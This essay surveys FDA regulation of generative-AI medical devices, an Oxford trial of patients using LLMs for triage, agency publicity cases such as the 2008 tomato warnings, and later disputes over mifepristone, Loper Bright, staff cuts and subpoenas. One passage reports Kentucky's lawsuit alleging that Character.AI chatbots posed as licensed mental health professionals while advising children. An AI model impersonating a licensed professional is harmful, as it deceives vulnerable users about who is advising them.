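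The most consequential question for the FDA is whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterward. This is the first of the shifts Cortez described in 2019. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered this trade in guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to go through with it. The reluctance has some basis, since Herder and Cortez found that required follow-up studies often take years and that the FDA rarely threatens penalties when they run late. Monitoring also requires people, and the agency has since lost staff.

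The FDA is already running a smaller version of the trade in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts some companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. In the same article, a government spokesperson says the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. That seems to conflict with the authorization of UpDoc, the diabetes program with a patient-facing LLM. Perhaps the FDA authorized UpDoc later or classifies it differently.

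None of the FDA's ideas is policy yet. The agency says on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the document is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal authority, the question over which Pre-Cert failed. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the main guidance took several more years.

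### What happened when patients asked

A randomized trial in *Nature Medicine* (2026) gives the best reason to doubt that an exam for LLMs would be enough. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

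When given the scenarios directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in about 56%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 45%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions.

The failure came largely from how participants and the LLM communicated. Participants often didn't know what information to provide, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. Two of them described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the LLM advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, points out that LLMs do well in simulated studies when they receive a structured summary of the case. Doctors learn to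 produce those summaries by asking patients the right questions, but in the trial the patients had to produce them themselves.

Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the trouble real people had. This is evidence against relying on the FDA's first stage alone, and for a second stage with real users. It also supports Cortez's wish to measure performance, as long as regulators measure the patient and the LLM together. The FDA has raised the possibility of such joint measurement for devices that work in a team with a clinician.

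All three LLMs date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Newer systems may ask better questions, which would address the main weakness the trial exposed. The evidence on models released in between is mixed. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* reports that several versions were good at spotting emergencies, but most were unreliable in less urgent cases. Only o4-mini and its "high" setting were better than laypeople at recognizing when a patient could safely stay at home, and they caught only half of those cases. These tests again measured the models alone, so they don't show how well a worried person would do using one.

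### The case for a lighter hand

The age of those models also supports the case against strict review. Careful researchers took so long to run and publish a trial that the models they tested were obsolete when it appeared. If the FDA required a similar study before every release, patients would always be using older models, which might be more dangerous than the new ones. Monitoring after sale at least covers the software people are using.

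Someone without a doctor, or with a three-week wait for one, will probably search the web. A chatbot can help that person if it is better than the search, even if it is worse than a good physician. The 2024 models were no better than a search, but a newer model that is better could do a lot of good while still falling short of Cortez's professional standard.

Strict rules may also steer companies away from the products that most need checking. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Patients will turn to general chatbots if only dedicated medical LLMs have to pass an exam, undergo a trial and get a license.

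Licensing poses its own difficulty because boards made up largely of doctors have a stake in which tasks are reserved for doctors. Utah has an experimental program in which AI renews certain prescriptions without a doctor. Law360 reports that the state's medical licensing board wants the program stopped and argues that only licensed doctors can prescribe. The board also cites patient safety, and it may be right about that, but its argument that only doctors can prescribe would apply even to an AI that made fewer mistakes than doctors do.

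These are better arguments for quick, repeated testing than for no oversight. A company can measure its own chatbot's errors, but patients can't. The argument about general chatbots could also support wider regulation, since applying the same rules to them would close the gap.

The most immediate legal dispute is whether health chatbots for patients should be regulated as medical devices. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records that they upload. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that such products already fall under the FDA's authority, however they are marketed. Mondaq's *States Confront Oversight of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* notes that the exclusion for software that advises health professionals doesn't cover tools for patients.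 Yet the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI tools are devices, according to Covington. Until the agency decides, no regulator is carrying out the product half of Cortez's plan for the chatbots that most people use. States have begun to act on their own. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, alleging among other things that some of its chatbots had posed as licensed mental health professionals while advising children.

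## Agency information and political pressure on the FDA

In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, Cortez (2011) argued that agencies use publicity to press companies they suspect of breaking the law, without the hearing that a formal case would require. When the FDA accuses a company in a press release, customers and investors react within hours, and the company can lose more than any fine would have cost. The same accusation in a private letter may have little effect. Three years later, Cortez criticized the FDA's warnings to software makers as too weak. The two criticisms are consistent because the force of a warning depends largely on who hears it.

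### The tomato warnings of 2008

In the spring of 2008, 57 people fell ill with salmonella. On June 3 the FDA told consumers in New Mexico and Texas that certain raw red tomatoes appeared to be the cause. Four days later it recommended that shops and restaurants stop selling those types unless they came from places it had ruled out as sources. On June 13 an FDA official told reporters that the agency suspected tomatoes from Florida or Mexico. The growers' tomatoes had not caused the outbreak, and on July 17 the FDA lifted the warning and turned its attention to hot peppers.

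McDonald's, Wal-Mart and other big buyers had canceled their orders at once. Growers put their losses at more than $100 million (Flynn, 2016, *Another tomato grower loses claim regarding 2008 outbreak*). The FDA had never ordered a recall or banned sales, so the growers had no order to appeal.

A group of growers from Florida and Georgia sued under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but they lost. In *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Wallach (2015) rejected the lower court's view that only an action with legal force can be a taking, since coercion or a legal threat may be enough. But the FDA had only given out information, and the growers could still sell to anyone who would buy. Wallach wrote that the court was "not unsympathetic" and left it to Congress to set standards for agency publicity. He cited Cortez's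 article for the view that agencies should keep wide discretion but be held accountable for abusing it.

The courts had good reason to be careful, because an agency that must pay for every mistaken warning will wait for proof while people keep eating the food. By July 17 the FDA knew of more than 1,200 illnesses, according to Reason's *Tomato Growers Lose Millions Thanks to False FDA Warning*, an opinion piece that takes the growers' side. That many illnesses is a reason to warn early, though this warning did nothing to keep people away from the peppers.

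Cortez wanted agencies to publish standards for their announcements and follow them. He also asked Congress to declare that publicity used as a punishment is "final agency action". Courts normally review only final actions and have mostly treated press releases as too preliminary to count. The declaration would let judges decide whether an agency had abused its discretion. In return, Congress would give agencies stronger enforcement powers and more money, so they would have less need to shame companies.

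The proposal would have done little to help the tomato growers. The FDA wasn't punishing them, it may have acted reasonably on what it knew, and the crop would have rotted before a judge could rule. The proposal better suits cases where an agency announces an investigation of a named company before finding any wrongdoing.

The Administrative Conference of the United States had already called for published standards on agency publicity in 1973, after a study by the law professor Ernest Gellhorn. In a 2014 post for the Conference, Cortez reported that the FDA and the FTC had adopted some standards but most agencies had not. He had also looked at more than two dozen lawsuits over agency publicity and found courts very reluctant to step in. He thought the problem had grown since 1973, because tight budgets make publicity attractive, short online messages are easy to misread, and stock markets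 react faster.

*The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations* reports that drug companies' shares fell by an average of 3% in the first three days after an FDA advisory and 11% in the first five. Some of that drop would have followed any honest report of a dangerous side effect, so not all of it can be blamed on publicity.

An episode in September 2025 came close to what Cortez had feared from social media. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, wrote on LinkedIn that a lupus drug from Aurinia Pharmaceuticals had no proven direct benefit for patients, although the FDA had approved it in 2021. Aurinia's shares fell sharply and Tidmarsh deleted the post. The company sued him, alleging that he held a grudge against its chairman, a former business associate. Tidmarsh disputed the accusations and resigned in November. According to SMU, the trade publication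 *Pink Sheet* quoted Cortez on the affair.

### What the Administrative Conference adopted

In 2015 Cortez had a chance to turn his argument into policy when, as a consultant to the Conference, he wrote a 110-page report on agency publicity, with case studies of the FDA, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Conference's first draft, from October 2015, had the broad title *Agency Publicity Draft Recommendation* (Bourns, 2015). By March 2016 Bourns had written a new draft with a much narrower title, about consumer complaints in agency databases.

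The Conference adopted the narrow version that June. Under ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2016), an agency that publishes complaints online should explain where they come from and whether it has verified them. It should also consider people's privacy and, as far as practicable, let the companies named in the complaints respond or ask for corrections. Agencies don't have to follow the recommendation. The CV on SMU's website describes the report as "implemented" by the recommendation, but this overstates its effect, because the recommendation doesn't cover press releases or social media.

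Companies still make the complaint that Cortez took up in 2011. In *Business harmed without evidence and without due process* (2026), FTCLDF, a group that defends small farms, objects that agencies announce conclusions about food producers without first sending them a notice of violation.

### Databases and missing data

Cortez put the part of his research that the Conference had accepted into a longer article, "Regulation by Database" (2018). At the time, the federal government published 195,245 searchable databases. Some contain unflattering facts about companies or people, and agencies increasingly publish such facts to change behavior as well as to inform. For example, a bank that knows its customers' complaints will appear online has a reason to settle them, even if no rule requires it to.

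The FDA's MAUDE database, which collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, illustrates the difficulty. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, and the FDA warns users about the limits of the data. The number of reports also doesn't account for how many people use a device, so a popular and fairly safe pump may look worse than a dangerous one that few hospitals buy. Cortez used case studies of six data sets, including ones from the FDA and Medicare, to draw up "Good Government Data Practices" for collecting, checking and presenting information. He wanted agencies to act as "stewards" of data, not just publishers.

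Publishing raw reports quickly can be justified because checking them takes time, and parents would rather hear of a suspected fault in a baby carrier before investigators have confirmed it. But a company can also have good reasons to oppose publication. In 2012 a federal judge stopped the Consumer Product Safety Commission from posting a report that linked a company's product to an infant's death, because the report was misleading. The company succeeded where the tomato growers failed partly because Congress had written accuracy requirements for the commission's database. The ruling is decent evidence for Cortez's view that once courts have a standard to apply, they can protect companies.

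Agencies can also do harm by withholding information. In "Information Mischief under the Trump Administration" (2019), Cortez accused the first Trump administration of removing public information, scrubbing terms from government websites, censoring scientists and manipulating data. He acknowledged that earlier presidents had information policies, but thought Trump's were more cynical. He also argued that the administration used "transparency" as a pretext for weakening regulations, especially environmental ones. In 2018, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to limit its use of studies whose underlying data were not public. The agency said outsiders should be able to check the science behind its rules. Critics replied that many health studies rely on confidential patient records, so the rule would exclude some of the best evidence on pollution.

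The law professor Helen Norton praised the article in Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend work they like. The administration's defenders can fairly say that voters elect a president to change what agencies do, including what they publish. That argument justifies a new web page on energy policy much better than it justifies altered data. Courts have a harder time telling the two apart, since few laws require an agency to keep a particular page online. Cortez has returned to the subject during Trump's second term, with talks on public information at the FDA in September 2025 and on abuse of the government's "information power" in May 2026.

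"Hortatory Mandates" (2023), which Cortez wrote with the health law professor Lindsay Wiley, is about legal commands with little or no punishment behind them, unlike publicity, which lets an agency punish without a legal command. "Hortatory" means urging, and these mandates are written as orders but work mainly as strong advice. The federal requirement to have health insurance became one in 2019, when Congress's reduction of the penalty to zero took effect. People who obey the law because it is the law may still comply. But if officials never enforce a mandate, everyone else may learn to ignore the next one, and critics can reasonably object to a government that orders what it doesn't intend to require.

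### Mifepristone and Loper Bright

Since 2023 Cortez has spent more of his time defending the FDA, first against a court in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone. The agency approved the drug in 2000 and later allowed pharmacies to dispense it, sellers to mail it, and some health professionals other than doctors to prescribe it. In November 2022 doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued. They argued that pregnancy is not a serious illness, so the FDA should not have approved the drug under a procedure meant for such illnesses, and that the agency had then dropped safeguards without adequate evidence. The FDA responded that long experience and many studies showed that serious complications were rare.

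In April 2023, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk sided with the challengers in the order that Joanna Grossman, Cortez and Mohapatra attacked within days. The Supreme Court kept the order from taking effect. In June 2024 it ruled unanimously that the challengers had no right to sue because the FDA's decisions had not injured them, and it didn't decide whether the FDA had acted lawfully. Idaho, Kansas and Missouri continued the case, and Louisiana filed its own in October 2025. States have a stronger claim to injury than doctors who don't prescribe the drug. The states say that they pay to treat complications and that mailed pills defeat their abortion laws.

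"Who Regulates Abortion Now?" (2025), by Cortez and Joanna Grossman, examines how power is divided between the FDA and the states. The Supreme Court returned abortion to elected lawmakers in 2022, but the federal government still decides which drugs may be sold. In the *Washington University Law Review*, Sharkey and Kenny call state limits on FDA-approved drugs "the next preemption frontier". Preemption is the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. GenBioPro, which makes generic mifepristone, relied on this rule in 2023 when it sued West Virginia over the state's abortion restrictions.

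A federal appeals court ruled for West Virginia in July 2025, by two votes to one. The majority held that Congress had not clearly taken away the states' traditional power over health and abortion when it told the FDA to make sure mifepristone was used safely. The best argument for the drug company that sued is that FDA approval would mean little if each state could ban any drug it disliked. In 2014 a federal judge blocked Massachusetts from banning Zohydro, an opioid the FDA had approved. But Massachusetts had second-guessed the FDA on safety, while West Virginia restricts abortion by any method, so a court could consistently accept one ban and reject the other.

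Two weeks after its mifepristone ruling, the Supreme Court ended 40 years of judicial deference to agencies' readings of the law in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that judges should decide what a law means, and that deference had let agencies change their readings from one administration to the next. That September, Cortez took the agencies' side in "Inter-Loper: Loper Bright and Judicial Intrusion on Agency Prerogatives", a post for Harvard's *Bill of Health* blog.

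His objection is consistent with his earlier call for courts to police agencies' press releases. There he wanted judges to stop agencies from abusing their power, which is different from letting judges choose the best reading of a technical statute. After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and judges still review the FDA's scientific findings under a separate, more forgiving test. The risk to the FDA is greatest where a scientific question looks like a question about the meaning of words, such as whether a product counts as a drug or a device.

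### Staff cuts and subpoenas

By 2025 the pressure on the FDA was coming from its parent department, Health and Human Services. *The FDA's Crisis is Everyone's Crisis* (Zettler and Cortez, 2025), published in *JAMA*, recounts that on April 1 the department fired about 3,500 FDA employees, nearly a fifth of the staff. The department also forced out the heads of the FDA's vaccine and tobacco centers and its chief medical officer. The FDA had already lost roughly 700 people in February, including some who worked on food and device safety, though the government called some back. Agencies could hire no more than one person for every four who left.

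The department said its wider cuts would save taxpayers $1.8 billion a year, and that the cuts at the FDA would spare inspectors and the staff who review drugs, devices and food. In June 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, the new head of the vaccine center, cited chronic disease, high drug prices and slow approvals as reasons to change how the FDA works, according to AABB's *Makary, Prasad Outline New Priorities at FDA* (2025). They proposed faster decisions, more use of generative AI in reviewing applications, and more reliance on data from everyday care. Many people who opposed the firings would agree that approvals are too slow, but reviewers will probably work more slowly without the colleagues who arranged inspections and managed files.

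The FDA has since replaced some of the staff it lost. RealClearHealth's *FDA Dysfunction Threatens U.S. Biotech Leadership* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the agency's leaders, put the net loss since the start of 2025 at just over 1,300 people. But headcount does not measure experience. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA during Trump's first term, wrote in *Making the FDA Great Again* that about half of the roughly 100 clinical reviewers at the agency's cancer center had left since January 2025, and that departures had set parts of the agency back almost two decades. His service under Trump makes political hostility an unlikely explanation for his criticism. The drug center's leadership also changed repeatedly. Richard Pazdur, a veteran cancer regulator, took over after Tidmarsh resigned in November 2025 and announced his retirement about three weeks later. Tracy Beth Høeg became acting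 director in December.

Cortez's most recent dispute with the administration is about doctors who provide gender-affirming care to minors. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced more than 20 subpoenas to such doctors and clinics. It said it was investigating health care fraud and false statements, among other matters. One of its theories involves off-label use. Doctors may lawfully prescribe drugs off-label and often do, but a company can break the law by promoting an off-label use.

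In *Using FDA Law to Threaten Medical Practice* (2026), Grossman, Cortez and Zettler warned that the department's legal arguments could be used against doctors who prescribe off-label for any reason, such as an oncologist who treats one cancer with a drug approved for another. The warning follows from a distinction Cortez drew ten years earlier, in *The Statutory Case against Off-Label Promotion*, between manufacturers and their claims, which the FDA regulates, and the practice of medicine, which it does not. In that article he also defended strict limits on what companies may say, so he can't consistently object to every off-label investigation. A doctor whom a drug company pays to recommend an unapproved use is a plausible target.

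The department would have to show that it was looking for such conduct, not ordinary prescribing. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston threw out the department's subpoena to Boston Children's Hospital, finding that its real purpose was to interfere with the state's protection of gender-affirming care.
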